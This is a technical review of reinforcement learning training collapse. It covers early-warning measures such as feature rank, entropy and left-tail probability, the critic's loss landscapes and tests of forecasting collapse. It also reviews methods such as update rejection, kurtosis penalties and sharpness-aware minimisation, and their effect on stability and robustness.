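A run can also stop improving without any loss of plasticity. In *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) found that some plateaus arise because loss estimates from limited samples become a poor guide to the true objective, and they ruled out lost capacity as the cause. A flat training curve is therefore not enough to diagnose a damaged network. Their finding concerns runs that level off, though, and does not explain why a policy that used to walk stops walking.

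### Which signs change before the return falls

A measurement of the learner can warn of collapse only if it changes before the collapse. Moalla and colleagues tracked several such measurements during training, but mostly as smoothed averages of five runs, which can obscure the order of events within a run.

| Measurement | When it changed | Weakness as a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the pre-activations | Grew throughout training, well before any collapse | Grew in every task, including those with no collapse |
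| Policy's feature rank | Declined gradually, then collapsed together with the return | Declined in five games, but the return collapsed in only three |
| Critic's feature rank | Usually fell after the return did, but fell early in Gravitar, a game with rare rewards | Was still high when the policy collapsed on Phoenix |
| Capacity loss | Worsened during training and rose sharply around the rank collapse | Requires extra training at every checkpoint |
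| Probability ratios beyond the clip | Became extreme around the rank collapse | Showed no clear link to the rank while the rank was high |

The pre-activations gave the earliest but least specific signal. The policy's rank is more promising, although in at least two games it declined and the policy did not collapse within 100 million frames. Those policies might have collapsed later, which would make the decline a very early warning instead of a false alarm.

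*Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (2026) gives further reasons for caution about rank and dormant units, based on 234 SAC runs. It studies value divergence, in which the critic's estimates grow out of control. On HalfCheetah, about three quarters of the critic's units went dormant and the critics met the paper's criteria for a collapsed representation, but their values did not diverge. The criteria are also fragile. One compares the rank with its peak, but in 204 runs the rank was highest before training, so part of the fall may reflect ordinary learning. Another requires more than half of the units to be dormant. On Ant, the median share was between 50.7% and 51.7%, and with the threshold raised to 55%, two of the four settings no longer counted as collapsed.

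Policy entropy changes in opposite directions in different studies. In *Unveiling the Black Box*, Goel, Moore and colleagues (2025) used PPO and a deep Q-learning method to train simulated attackers to break into computer networks. They report that entropy falls well before a problem shows up in overall performance. Moalla and colleagues found high entropy in their collapsed Atari policies.

In the cyberattack study, collapse mainly means that an agent locks onto a few actions, which need not involve a large fall in return. Entropy also tends to fall in successful training, as an agent settles on good actions, so the fall would be a useful warning only if it were faster or larger in runs that later failed. The study covers a single simulated setting, so it can't establish how often such a warning would be right elsewhere.

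Ordinary training losses can give no sign of collapse. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) studied agents that learn a model of their environment. On one task, five of eight runs collapsed, yet the model's error on held-out data kept falling throughout. With the same seed and settings, a run collapsed on one type of graphics card, ending with an average return of −32, but reached 158 on another. So even knowing the starting network and all the settings may not be enough to predict which runs will fail.

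### The critic has a different landscape

Some researchers also look for signs of instability in the critic's loss landscape, which is easily confused with the return landscape. Liu, Guo and Gill (2026) map the critic's landscape in *Visualizing Critic Match Loss Landscapes for Interpretation of Online Reinforcement Learning*. They vary the critic's weights instead of the policy's and plot the critic's prediction error on a fixed batch of states. The policy is the same at every point on the map, so the map can't show a cliff in return.

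Mapping the critic's error also requires artificially fixing the values that the critic is trained to predict. During training, these targets change along with the policy and the critic, so there is no single surface to draw. Liu and colleagues usually freeze the targets at the end of training. For the map's axes, they use the two main directions in which the critic's weights moved during the run. They define sharpness as the largest rise in error on a small circle around the final weights, divided by the interquartile range of the error over the whole map (the spread of the middle half of its values).

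On this measure, stable runs had sharper critics. Liu and colleagues used ADHDP, an actor-critic method that updates both networks at every simulation step. The critic's sharpness was 7.95 in a run that learned to balance a pole on a cart and 0.27 in one that failed to control a spacecraft's orientation. *Adapting Critic Match Loss Landscape Visualization to Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by the same researchers, compares SAC and ADHDP on the spacecraft task. SAC succeeded with a sharpness of 0.73, while ADHDP failed with 0.11.

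They take low sharpness as a sign of unstable training, because a critic in a flat region of its loss gets little guidance on how to improve. For policies, flatness is usually considered a good sign, because the return survives small changes to the policy. These readings are compatible, since flatness protects a policy that already has a high return but leaves a critic stuck when its error is large.

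However, these numbers are weak evidence for a general rule. The first comparison changes the task and the second changes the algorithm, and the researchers chose the pole and spacecraft runs as typical examples of success and failure. Because the score is divided by the interquartile range, high peaks elsewhere on a map can lower it even if the ground around the final weights stays the same. The researchers also describe SAC's landscape as a broad, smooth basin and ADHDP's as having sharp curvature, yet SAC has the higher sharpness score.

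### How the landscape could still be involved

Most of these findings are compatible with the landscape account if changes in the learner do harm by moving the policy into fragile regions. A step 6.6 times too long is harmless where return changes gradually, but not near a cliff. If lost features make each update change the actions in many states at once, more of the possible updates should end in failure, and the left-tail probability (LTP) should rise. A shrinking σ also weakens the smoothing that Wang and colleagues attributed to random actions, so the return landscape could become rougher as PPO's loss becomes sharper.

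Flatness could even be part of the damage. In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Prakash, He and colleagues found that before networks fail to learn a new task, most of the meaningful curvature of the loss is already gone at the start of that task. They studied the training loss, though, not the return.

The distribution of returns after ordinary updates can't show whether collapse starts in the landscape or in the learner, because the learner produces the updates. A wide spread may mean that the landscape is rough or that the optimiser takes long steps. To tell these apart, researchers would have to measure the left-tail probability (LTP) using parameter changes of a fixed size, at the same checkpoints as feature rank and capacity loss. If the LTP rose before the rank fell, the landscape would be the better candidate for the original cause.

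A stronger test would copy checkpoints from shortly before a collapse, then continue training some copies unchanged and others with Adam's averages cleared. Clearing the averages does not change θ or the return landscape, so if it prevented the collapse, the optimiser must have contributed. A third group would use new networks trained to imitate the old policy. Imitation can change the LTP, as it did on Walker2d, so the comparison should include only new networks whose LTP matches the original's. If these new networks kept learning while the originals collapsed, the damage would be in the old network. If they collapsed just as often, the landscape around the policy would be the more likely cause.

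## Do the measurements forecast later failure?

Local measurements could forecast collapse whether its cause lies in the landscape or in the learner, so their value as warnings has to be tested separately from the question of cause. They predict a drop after the next update almost by definition. Nobody seems to have tested whether they also predict repeated instability, lasting collapse or the quality of the final policy. No published study appears to have measured a checkpoint's left-tail probability (LTP) and then followed the same run to its outcome.

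Rahn and colleagues measured LTPs for hundreds of policies on each task, but they compared the policies with one another and not with how each policy did later in training. Jabs and colleagues compared returns with critic values at the final checkpoint, when there was no more training to forecast. Wang and colleagues applied their smoothness test to randomly drawn policies and did not train them afterwards.

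### A drop after the next update

TD3 and SAC draw each training batch at random from the replay buffer, and the LTP procedure does the same. If the trial updates start from the same buffer and optimiser averages as the run, the run's next update comes from the same distribution as the trials. So if 50 of 1,000 tr ​updates cut the return to less than half its usual value, the next real update has about a 5% chance of doing so. PPO's trials resemble its real updates less closely, because a perturbed copy of the policy collects the data for each trial.

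The LTP doesn't identify which update will cause a drop, though. At a checkpoint with an LTP of 5%, always predicting "no drop" will be right 95% of the time, and knowing the LTP can't improve on that. The LTP becomes useful when checkpoints differ in risk, for instance when one has an LTP of 5% and another 0.1%.

*Is Q-learning an Ill-posed Problem?* (2025) illustrates how much the result of an update can depend on chance. Its algorithm repeatedly fits a neural network to a set of target values, and a successful policy at one iteration could be followed by a bad one at the next. The researchers saved the targets from each iteration, fitted 100 networks to them from different random starting weights, and tested the resulting policies. The returns varied widely at nearly every iteration, although all 100 networks had the same targets, so the information recorded before an update did not determine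 its result. Neither training error nor validation error correlated with the returns. Refitting a whole network is a far bigger change than one TD3 update, so this spread is weak evidence about the size of an LTP.

### Thousands of drops, few collapses

Each of Rahn and colleagues' TD3 runs made about 500,000 policy updates. If the LTP were 1% throughout, a run would have about 5,000 drops.

This figure assumes that the risk of a drop stays constant and that the policy recovers at the next update. If drops last longer, the policy spends less time at a high return and has fewer chances to drop again. The table assumes a 1% risk of a drop at each update while the return is high.

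| Average length of a drop | Drops in the run | Share of the run at a low return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 update | 4,950 | 1% |
| 10 updates | 4,550 | 9% |
| 100 updates | 2,500 | 50% |
| 1,000 updates | 450 | 91% |

If the LTP were 1% throughout training and drops lasted 100 updates on average, the policy would be failing at half of all evaluations. TD3 generally learns these tasks well, so either the LTP is 1% only during part of training or most drops last far fewer than 100 updates.

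A lasting collapse, by contrast, can happen only once in a run. Suppose every drop has the same small chance of being permanent. If that chance were about 1 in 7,200 and each run had 5,000 drops, half the runs would avoid a permanent drop. Whether a run collapses then depends mostly on whether its drops reverse, which the LTP does not measure.

Ranking checkpoints by LTP could put them in the wrong order of collapse risk. If one checkpoint has an LTP of 1% and 1 in 7,200 of its drops is permanent, while another has an LTP of 0.1% and 1 in 100 of its drops is permanent, the second is about seven times as likely to collapse at the next update. The auction task of Kumar and colleagues is an extreme case of poor recovery.

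A run can also collapse without any sudden drop. If every update reduced the policy's return by 0.1%, the return would halve in about 700 updates, and the LTP could stay at zero throughout.

Researchers could estimate the chance of recovery by continuing to train from the failed trial updates. At an LTP of 1%, a sample of 1,000 updates contains about ten failures. Training each of these for another 10,000 steps would increase the compute needed for the measurement by only a tenth. But even if all ten recovered, the true chance of a permanent drop could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Ten failures would be enough to detect the sort of trap found in the auction task, but not a risk of 1 in 7,200.

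### How long an LTP stays up to date

To forecast instability over the next 100,000 steps, an LTP would have to stay roughly valid through 50,000 policy updates. Rahn and colleagues have some evidence that it may not. To study the paths between policies, they picked twelve pairs of TD3 checkpoints. The checkpoints in each pair came from the same run and had similar returns but different spreads of post-update returns. In three pairs, the checkpoints were only 100,000 steps apart, the shortest interval between saved checkpoints. Two of those three pairs came from a single Walker2d run. Because the researchers chose the pairs for their contrast, the results show that the spread can change this quickly but not how often it does.

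The longest published follow-up of an LTP seems to be in another of their experiments, which measured it before and after 40 gradient steps of ordinary TD3 as a comparison for a method meant to reduce it. Those 40 steps are less than 0.01% of a training run, and the outcome measured was the LTP itself rather than the return.

Their survey could provide a first test with little extra work. With 60 runs per task and 10 checkpoints per run, it has 540 intervals between consecutive checkpoints for each task. If the researchers had also evaluated each policy frequently between checkpoints, they could check whether a high LTP at the start of an interval precedes more drops than the return alone would suggest. They would have to treat the 60 runs, not the 540 intervals, as the independent cases.

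In their cliff experiment, Sullivan and colleagues followed policies forward for 2,048 environment steps. We can't tell from the published averages how many of the 12 cliff checkpoints and how many of the 12 non-cliff checkpoints led to a large drop, so we can't work out how often a cliff correctly predicts one.

### The quality of the final policy

There is less reason to expect a link between the LTP and final quality, because the LTP describes updates that will not happen once training stops. A run can end with a policy that earns an excellent return but has an LTP of 10%. At the end of training, the LTP matters mainly because the last update could be a bad one, and saving several late checkpoints removes most of that risk. If three well-separated checkpoints each had an independent 5% chance of failure, all three would fail in one run out of 8,000 on average.

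Early measurements might still matter if rough regions slowed learning or steered it towards worse policies. But the maps made by Sullivan and colleagues probably can't be used to predict which runs of a task will end badly, because they barely differ between runs of the same task.

Nisioti and colleagues come closest to connecting a landscape measurement with later performance. Their agents learned twenty tasks in succession, or alternated between two. An agent's score was the return it had reached on each task when training moved on, minus any of that return it had lost by the end of the run. Scores were higher when the neighbourhoods of successive tasks overlapped more. This correlation held across all methods, and within the evolutionary and gradient-based methods separately.

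This result compares methods rather than individual runs, and it has other serious weaknesses as a forecast. Part of the score is the return at the end of each task, measured at the same time as the landscape. Calculating the overlap also requires testing policies on the next task, which someone monitoring a run might not have yet. Finally, forgetting an old task while learning a new one is different from losing the ability to do the current task.

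### What a thousand updates can detect

A sample of 1,000 updates with no failures rules out only LTPs above roughly 0.3%, at 95% confidence. If the true LTP were 0.3%, such a sample would still occur about 5% of the time, because 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Over 500,000 updates, an LTP of 0.3% would mean about 1,500 failures.

Ten failures in 1,000 trial updates give an estimated LTP of 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 1.8%. In the drop calculation, that interval corresponds to about 2,500 to 9,000 drops per run. Two policies with LTPs of 0.1% and 0.2% would average one and two failures per 1,000 updates, so chance could easily reverse their order. Showing that an LTP was below 0.01% would require about 30,000 trial updates without a failure. At 1,000 steps per rollout, that is 30 million simulation steps, the same number as in 30 complete TD3 runs.

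Even the standard sample of 1,000 updates can take as many simulation steps as one TD3 run, so checking ten checkpoints could take as many as ten more runs. For PPO, the rollouts account for a small share of the steps. If each trial update uses a full new batch of 32,768 steps, collecting these batches takes about 33 million steps, more than half of the 60 million in the whole PPO run. Jabs and colleagues likewise say that direct estimation takes a lot of computation and quickly becomes impractical for long or high-dimensional tasks.

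A smaller sample can still identify the riskiest checkpoints. With 50 trial updates, equivalent to about 5% of a TD3 run, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 92% if the LTP is 5%, but only 39% if it is 1%. Fifty returns are too few to locate the mode with a 100-bin histogram, so failure would have to be defined relative to something else, such as the median return.

For PPO, random changes to the weights might replace real updates, which would avoid collecting batches. Nisioti and colleagues found that PPO's neighbourhood was as narrow along its own updates as in random directions. For ReDo-PPO, a version that resets dormant units, the neighbourhood was about twice as wide along its updates, so the substitution would need checking for each algorithm. Even where the widths match, random changes and real updates may differ in how often they produce the rare failures that an LTP counts.

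A much simpler alternative to all these methods is to evaluate the policy regularly during training and go back to an earlier copy if the return falls and stays low. The million steps used to measure one TD3 checkpoint would be enough for 1,000 such evaluations, one for every 500 policy updates. This gives no advance warning, but it catches lasting collapse whatever the cause.

### Rare collapses and false alarms

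A good detector can produce mostly false alarms if collapse is rare. For example, a detector might catch 90% of the checkpoints that precede a collapse (its sensitivity) but also give a warning at 5% of the safe ones. If 1% of checkpoints precede a collapse, then out of 10,000 checkpoints it would correctly flag 90 of the 100 that precede a collapse and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 safe ones, so only about 15% of its warnings would be right.

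The detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.9% for half of its warnings to be correct at the same sensitivity. If 10% of checkpoints preceded a collapse, 67% of the original detector's warnings would be correct. Widening the period that counts as "before a collapse" has a similar effect because it includes more checkpoints, but it makes each warning less specific.

Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If a healthy run has 100 checkpoints and each has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 99.4%. In practice, neighbouring checkpoints tend to resemble each other, so false alarms would cluster and fewer runs would have one. Still, a rule that stopped training at the first warning could end a large share of healthy runs.

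Whether 15% precision is good enough depends on what the researcher does after a warning. Six or seven warnings for each real collapse are acceptable if the researcher only saves an extra copy of the policy each time, but ending the run at every warning would mostly end runs that would not have collapsed.

Studies that look mainly at failed runs can't provide a false-alarm rate. Goel and colleagues saw entropy fall before the return did, and concluded that the falling return is a symptom of an earlier failure in the policy. Falling entropy could be a useful forecast even if that causal claim is wrong, but judging it requires knowing how often entropy falls in the same way in runs that don't fail.

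*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, claims that most failed runs show warning signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly falls. It describes entropy as the most predictive sign and treats a steady decline from about 0.4 to below 0.05 as a warning of collapse. But *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports a language-model agent whose entropy reached 0.04 just before its performance improved from 28% to 59%, and another whose entropy dipped to 0.095 while it was winning. The two works may not measure entropy in the same way, but a threshold near 0.05 would have given at least one false alarm.

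### Forecasts tested on new runs

A pattern found in one run may not hold in others. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* tested a score for how well its agents' internal models capture reward. The correlation between this score and the return was −0.71 in one run that collapsed and as high as +0.79 in other runs, and both collapsing and healthy runs included positive and negative correlations. A rule for detecting collapse also did badly on a later set of twelve runs, with two correct detections, one false alarm and six misses.

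Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough forecasting test in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*. They trained SAC with an unusually wide critic and four updates per simulation step, which often makes the critic's value estimates grow out of control. An automatic check stopped a run if the critic's loss passed 100 million or its average value estimate passed a million. The check stopped 31 of 64 runs on Walker2d within 80,000 steps, and 11 of 32 on Ant.

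Their forecast used one number, the growth rate of the logarithm of the critic's average value estimate between steps 5,000 and 15,000. They chose this window on the first 32 Walker2d runs and kept it for all the others. They scored each run using a forecast fitted to the other runs.

The results are reported as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen run that later diverged had a higher risk score than a randomly chosen run that did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The growth rate of the value estimates scored 0.78 on Walker2d and 0.98 on Ant, while the share of dormant units scored below 0.4 on both. The size of the value estimates at step 15,000 did about as well as their growth rate. On Walker2d, the failures came 18,000 to 65,000 steps after the measurement, leaving plenty of time to act.

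Bu and colleagues then tested a rule that stops a run at step 15,000 if the growth rate is too high. On held-out Walker2d runs, it stopped 28, of which 22 would have diverged, and missed 9 others that did diverge. This saved 9.9% of the computing time, even after they added the time of a full run for each false alarm. A rule based on low return saved less than a quarter as much. On 21 new runs, with a threshold fixed in advance, the growth rule saved about a quarter of the time that perfect foresight would have saved.

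Of the runs the rule stopped, 79% would have diverged. That figure depends heavily on how common divergence was in these runs, nearly half of which would have diverged. The rule also stopped 6 of the 33 runs that would have survived, a false-alarm rate of 18%. If only 1% of runs were going to diverge, and the false-alarm and miss rates stayed the same, just 4% of the runs it stopped would have diverged.

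These forecasts also concern a failure of the critic, not a collapse in return. On Walker2d, the growth rate had almost no correlation with the best return a run reached. None of the Ant runs at this setting ever earned a positive return, so the near-perfect forecast there concerns agents that had not learned to walk. With TD3, the forecast did no better than chance. With networks and batches of standard size, none of 24 Walker2d runs diverged within 40,000 steps, even with 16 updates per step. The study is useful here as a model for testing LTP or cliffs.

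### A test for landscape measurements

A comparable test of the landscape would need five things:

1. A definition of the outcome and a minimum lead time, both fixed in advance. For example, a collapse could be a return below 20% of the run's earlier best for at least 100,000 steps, with the warning at least 20,000 steps before the fall.
2. Measurements at scheduled checkpoints in every run, healthy or not, using only data available at that point.
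3. Separate runs for fitting and scoring, and some tasks that play no part in the fitting. If checkpoints from one run appear on both sides, the forecast can succeed by recognising the run.
4. A baseline forecast from the current return, the recent variance of the return, policy entropy and the size of recent updates. The landscape measurement has to improve on all of these together. TD3's policy is deterministic and has no entropy, so its baseline would use the other three.
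5. Counts of correct warnings, misses and false alarms at the natural rate of collapse, along with the simulation steps that the measurements used.

The precision of such a test depends more on the number of collapses than on the number of checkpoints. If 10% of runs collapse, 300 runs would provide about 30 cases. A detector that identified 27 of them would have an estimated sensitivity of 90%, with a 95% interval from 74% to 97%. In TD3 runs of a million steps, measuring one checkpoint per run with 1,000 trial updates could double the computation required for the experiment. Using 50 trial updates would add about 5% but would miss many of the smaller risks.

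The table compares the existing studies with these requirements. The last two studies did not measure the return landscape, but their designs are closer to a real forecasting test.

| Study | Measurement | Later outcome | Scored on held-out runs | Compared with simpler signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahn and colleagues | LTP | Only the LTP, 40 gradient steps later | No | No |
| Sullivan and colleagues | Cliff along the gradient | Return after 2,048 steps | No | No |
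| Nisioti and colleagues | Overlap of neighbourhoods | Return lost on earlier tasks | No | No |
| Jabs and colleagues | Spread of post-update returns | None | No | No |
| Bu and colleagues | Growth of the critic's values | Divergence of the critic | Yes | Yes, including return |
| *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* | Entropy combined with a second sign | Lasting collapse of language-model agents | Yes, three collapses | Yes, entropy alone |

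The alarm in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* was calibrated on four earlier collapses and then caught all three held-out collapses of the kind it was meant to detect, 13 to 73 training steps in advance. This is encouraging, but a detector that catches only 37% of such collapses would also catch all three about one time in twenty.

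## Does moving to smoother regions make training steadier or policies better?

Researchers can test whether rough neighbourhoods cause failures by moving a policy to a smoother region and checking whether failures become rarer. Several groups have tried this, but they use the word "stable" for three different results: a narrower spread of returns after alternative updates, fewer collapses during training, and a better final policy, meaning one that earns more or keeps more of its return when conditions change. A policy can have one of these without the others. For example, if a robot falls at the first step after every update, its returns have no spread, but its policy is still poor.

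### Paths between policies from the same run

Rahn and colleagues first checked whether a route exists from a noisy neighbourhood to a smooth one. They took pairs of TD3 policies that had similar mean returns but different spreads, and evaluated policies on the straight line between them:

θ(α) = αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂

At α = 0.5, each weight is the average of the two policies' corresponding weights. The resulting policy has no obvious reason to work, because two networks can compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order. Averaging their weights would then mix units that have unrelated roles.

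The line between two policies from different runs crossed long stretches of poor return. For two policies from the same run, the neighbourhood changed from noisy to smooth along the line without any such stretch, although the policies were at least 100,000 training steps apart.

A larger test used 500 pairs of policies from the same run and 500 from different runs on each of the four Brax tasks. The researchers placed 100 policies along the line between each pair and added random noise to the weights, with a standard deviation of 0.0003, to estimate the average return nearby. They counted a collapse wherever the return fell below 10% of the lower endpoint's return. Pairs from different runs had far more collapses than pairs from the same run, which had almost none. A smaller test with PPO on four Atari games showed the same contrast.

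The 10% threshold misses shallower valleys. Between policies that earn 2,000 and 3,000, the return has to fall below 200 to count, so a long stretch at 500 would not count. The twelve same-run pairs provide better evidence against shallow valleys. The researchers evaluated 1,000 noisy copies at each point along the line between the two policies, and the mean return stayed roughly constant or changed smoothly, even though the spread differed between the ends.

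Rahn and colleagues suggest that each run specialises in one family of behaviours. The policies in a run also share their starting weights, which may keep their hidden units in matching roles. In either case, smooth neighbourhoods can be reached from noisy ones. However, drawing the line between them requires a smooth policy as the endpoint, and ordinary training does not necessarily follow that line.

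### Rejecting updates that lead to fragile policies

To find smoother regions without a known destination, Rahn and colleagues filtered TD3's own updates. Their algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Make N alternative updates to the current policy θ and record the return after each.
2. Draw a new minibatch and compute one proposed update, which gives θ′.
3. Make N alternative updates to θ′ and record those returns too.
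4. Calculate the CVaR (the mean of the worst outcomes) for both sets of returns.
5. Accept θ′ if CVaR(θ′) ≥ (1 − δ) × CVaR(θ), where δ is a small tolerance. Otherwise, restore the networks and the replay buffer to their state before the update.

Because of step 3, the algorithm checks one update further ahead than an ordinary evaluation does, so it can reject a θ′ with an excellent return if many of the updates after it would fail.

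The algorithm uses CVaR instead of the left-tail probability (LTP) because it could lower LTP just by making the policy uniformly bad. The researchers found that averaging the worst 10% of returns gave the best balance between robustness and performance.

The tolerance lets small losses accumulate. With δ at 5% and a current CVaR of 2,000, the algorithm accepts any proposal with a CVaR of at least 1,900, then compares the next proposal with the value it just accepted. Forty 5% losses in a row would leave 13% of the original CVaR. Comparing each proposal with the best CVaR so far would prevent this.

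The researchers ran the algorithm for 40 gradient steps from at least ten starting policies per task, with five runs from each. The LTP fell more with rejection than with ordinary TD3. The comparison with TD3 is needed because a policy in an unusually noisy neighbourhood will often move to a less noisy one by chance.

So TD3 already produces some updates that lead to smoother regions, and selecting them is enough to lower the LTP. But 40 steps are weak evidence about training as a whole. The rule also selects for a good lower tail, which nearly guarantees a lower LTP. Over a full run, the rule might block updates that pass through a fragile region on the way to a much better policy.

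A theorem in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) shows that a sequence of updates can lead to policies that rarely lose much return when perturbed, if each update has a small enough chance of making the policy worse. But the theorem assumes that the initial policy already has low return variance, and that every iteration finds the best of all the policies that meet this limit on the chance of getting worse, whereas TD3 with rejection only accepts or refuses one proposal at a time.

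### Penalising extreme returns in the critic

Jabs and colleagues trained PPO with this kind of rejection for full runs of 60 million steps, as a comparison for a cheaper method of their own. Their method avoids sampling alternative updates. It replaces PPO's critic with a distributional critic, which predicts a range of possible returns instead of one average. The critic represents this range, Z, by 51 quantiles, from which the method calculates the skewness and the kurtosis. Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails are:

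Kurt(Z) = E[(Z − E[Z])⁴] / σ⁴

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and rare extreme outcomes push it higher. One version of the method subtracts a multiple of the kurtosis from the estimated advantage, and the other subtracts a multiple of the skewness:

Âₜ ← Âₜ − w × Kurt(Z(sₜ)) or Âₜ ← Âₜ − w × Skew(Z(sₜ))

The table gives the standard deviation of returns after alternative updates, averaged over ten seeds.

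| Task | PPO | PPO with rejection | Distributional critic only | With kurtosis penalty | With skewness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 94 | 77 | 98 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 313 | 413 | 288 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 234 | 58 | 142 |
| Walker2d | 799 | 643 | 1,246 | 196 | 227 |

The kurtosis penalty reduced the spread by about 75% on Walker2d and Hopper and by 27% on Ant, but increased it by 56% on HalfCheetah. On Walker2d, the distributional critic alone widened the spread, so the improvement there came from the penalties.

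Rejection narrowed the spread by 12% to 20% on three tasks and widened it by 40% on HalfCheetah. CVaR averages only the worst returns, so a policy can pass the test even if greater variation among its good returns raises its standard deviation. Without LTPs, we can't tell whether the HalfCheetah policies failed more often or just had more varied successes.

Jabs and colleagues report these narrower spreads alongside similar final returns. They did not count how often the return collapsed during training, so the 75% reduction does not mean 75% fewer collapses.

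### Why the penalties might work

The improvement is also hard to explain from the printed formulas, in which the moments depend only on the state. Subtracting such a number from the advantage doesn't change the average policy gradient, just as subtracting the ordinary critic's prediction doesn't. The penalties could still affect training through PPO's clip, or the code may calculate the moments separately for each action, which would let the penalty favour some actions over others.

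As printed, the skewness penalty also rewards the long tail of bad outcomes that a safety measure should discourage. Such a tail gives the distribution negative skewness, and subtracting a negative number raises the advantage. With w = 0.1 and a skewness of −4, the formula adds 0.4. Even so, the spread narrowed on three tasks.

Jabs and colleagues offer another explanation, that the penalties help where the critic tracks the return poorly. This table shows their correlations between critic values and returns alongside the effect of the kurtosis penalty.

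| Task | Correlation of critic values with returns | Change in spread with kurtosis penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 0.20 | −75% |
| Ant | 0.49 | −27% |
| Hopper | 0.50 | −75% |
| HalfCheetah | 0.74 | +56% |

Ant and Hopper have almost the same correlation but very different improvements, so the evidence for the explanation comes mainly from HalfCheetah, where the correlation was highest and the penalty made the result worse. With four tasks, the highest correlation and the worst result would fall on the same task by chance one time in four. HalfCheetah is also the task where a fall does not end the episode, which could affect both the critic and the penalty.

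The correlations also don't test the researchers' stated hypothesis, which concerns whether the variance of the critic's values rises and falls with the variance of the returns over many post-update distributions. The researchers measured whether individual values and returns moved together at the final checkpoint. A direct test would be to improve the critic on one task, for example by giving it more updates, and check whether the spread narrowed.

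### Flat reward and robustness to changed actions

Flatness might also make the finished policy more robust. In *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Lee and Yoon (2025) call a maximum θ* 𝓔-flat if the expected return stays exactly the same for every parameter change of length up to 𝓔 and falls for some longer change. Similarly, they call a policy Δ-action robust if its return stays the same when every action changes by any amount up to Δ and falls for some larger change.

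Their proof connects the two definitions for a Gaussian policy with a fixed amount of randomness:

1. Changing the parameters by ε shifts the mean action in a state by about Jε. J is the Jacobian, which records how strongly each parameter affects each action.
2. Shifting the mean of a Gaussian policy has the same effect as adding that shift to its actions.
3. If the return does not change under any ε up to length 𝓔, it therefore does not change under the resulting action shifts either.

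From this they conclude that the policy is Δ*-action robust, with

Δ* ≤ ‖J‖𝓔 + O(𝓔²)

However, this is an upper limit on Δ*, and a guarantee of robustness needs a lower limit. With ‖J‖ = 20 and 𝓔 = 0.01, the policy tolerates action changes of at most about 0.2 and may tolerate none.

The argument also covers only action changes that a small change in parameters can produce. If a network's outputs are stuck at their limits, small changes to its weights may not affect its actions. Its return landscape is then flat, but one misfiring motor could still topple a robot it controls. To infer robustness from flatness, researchers need to know that the parameter changes altered the actions.

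### How sharpness-aware training works

Lee and Yoon look for flat maxima with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a technique from supervised learning. SAM changes each PPO step as follows:

1. Calculate the gradient g of PPO's loss at θ.
2. Move temporarily to θ + ρg/‖g‖, a distance ρ in the direction that makes the loss worse fastest.
3. Calculate a new gradient there.
4. Return to θ and apply the new gradient.

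If the temporary point lies just over the edge of a narrow peak, the gradient there points back towards safer parameters. In a navigation task, ordinary PPO took the shortest path, through a narrow gap between two obstacles. PPO with SAM stayed further from the obstacles, so a small error in its actions was less likely to cause a collision.

SAM flattens PPO's loss, which can differ from the return, and only over a short distance. Lee and Yoon set this distance, ρ, to 0.01 for Hopper. Their policy network has about 9,000 weights, so a step that moves every weight by the full learning rate of 0.0003 has a length of about 0.028, nearly three times ρ. PPO takes 320 steps per batch. Flatness within ρ therefore may not protect the policy from PPO's updates.

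Pushing harder for flatness with a larger ρ may cause the instability it is meant to prevent. On Hopper, values of 0.001 and 0.005 brought little benefit, 0.01 worked best, and 0.05 and 0.1 made training unstable and reduced performance. However, another passage in the paper names 0.05 as the best value, so the useful range is uncertain.

### Robustness to changed actions, bodies and rewards

Lee and Yoon trained PPO with and without SAM on three MuJoCo tasks, with five seeds each. They then added noise to the actions, made the torso 20% heavier or reduced ground friction by 12%. Separately, they added noise to the rewards during training and evaluated the policy under normal conditions. The table shows how much of its normal return each policy kept, with ordinary PPO first and PPO with SAM second.

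| Change | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action noise | 31% / 76% | 46% / 61% | 12% / 40% |
| Heavier torso | 80% / 95% | 48% / 100% | 16% / 102% |
| Lower friction | 101% / 100% | 51% / 78% | 95% / 101% |
| Noisy training rewards | 77% / 92% | 93% / 96% | 46% / 83% |

SAM improved robustness without lowering the return under normal conditions on these tasks. In the action-noise comparison on HalfCheetah, it raised that return from 4,758 to 6,523. PPO with SAM also learned faster on Hopper, reaching a return of 3,000 after 365,000 simulation steps, compared with 430,000 for ordinary PPO. This Hopper comparison doesn't measure how often either method collapsed.

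Flatness may not be the reason for the improvement. Lee and Yoon measured the largest curvature around each policy, and SAM reduced it from 15,193 to 276 on HalfCheetah, from 7,240 to 272 on Walker2d and from 131 to 81 on Hopper. Hopper had the smallest reduction, yet SAM raised the share of return its policy kept with a heavier torso from 48% to 100%. Ordinary PPO's Hopper policy had a lower curvature (131) than SAM's HalfCheetah policy (276) but coped much worse with the extra weight. Curvatures are hard to compare between tasks, but robustness does not appear to rise consistently with flatness in these results.

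SAM could also help by guiding PPO to different behaviour, such as a steadier gait, that happens to lie in a flat region of the return landscape. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare policies with similar returns and gaits but different curvature.

A similar comparison using TRPO instead of PPO adds less support than it seems to, because the published TRPO results for the heavier torso and lower friction are identical to the PPO results on all three tasks. Only the action-noise results are clearly separate measurements. Under action noise, SAM raised the share of return that TRPO kept on HalfCheetah from 31% to 72%.

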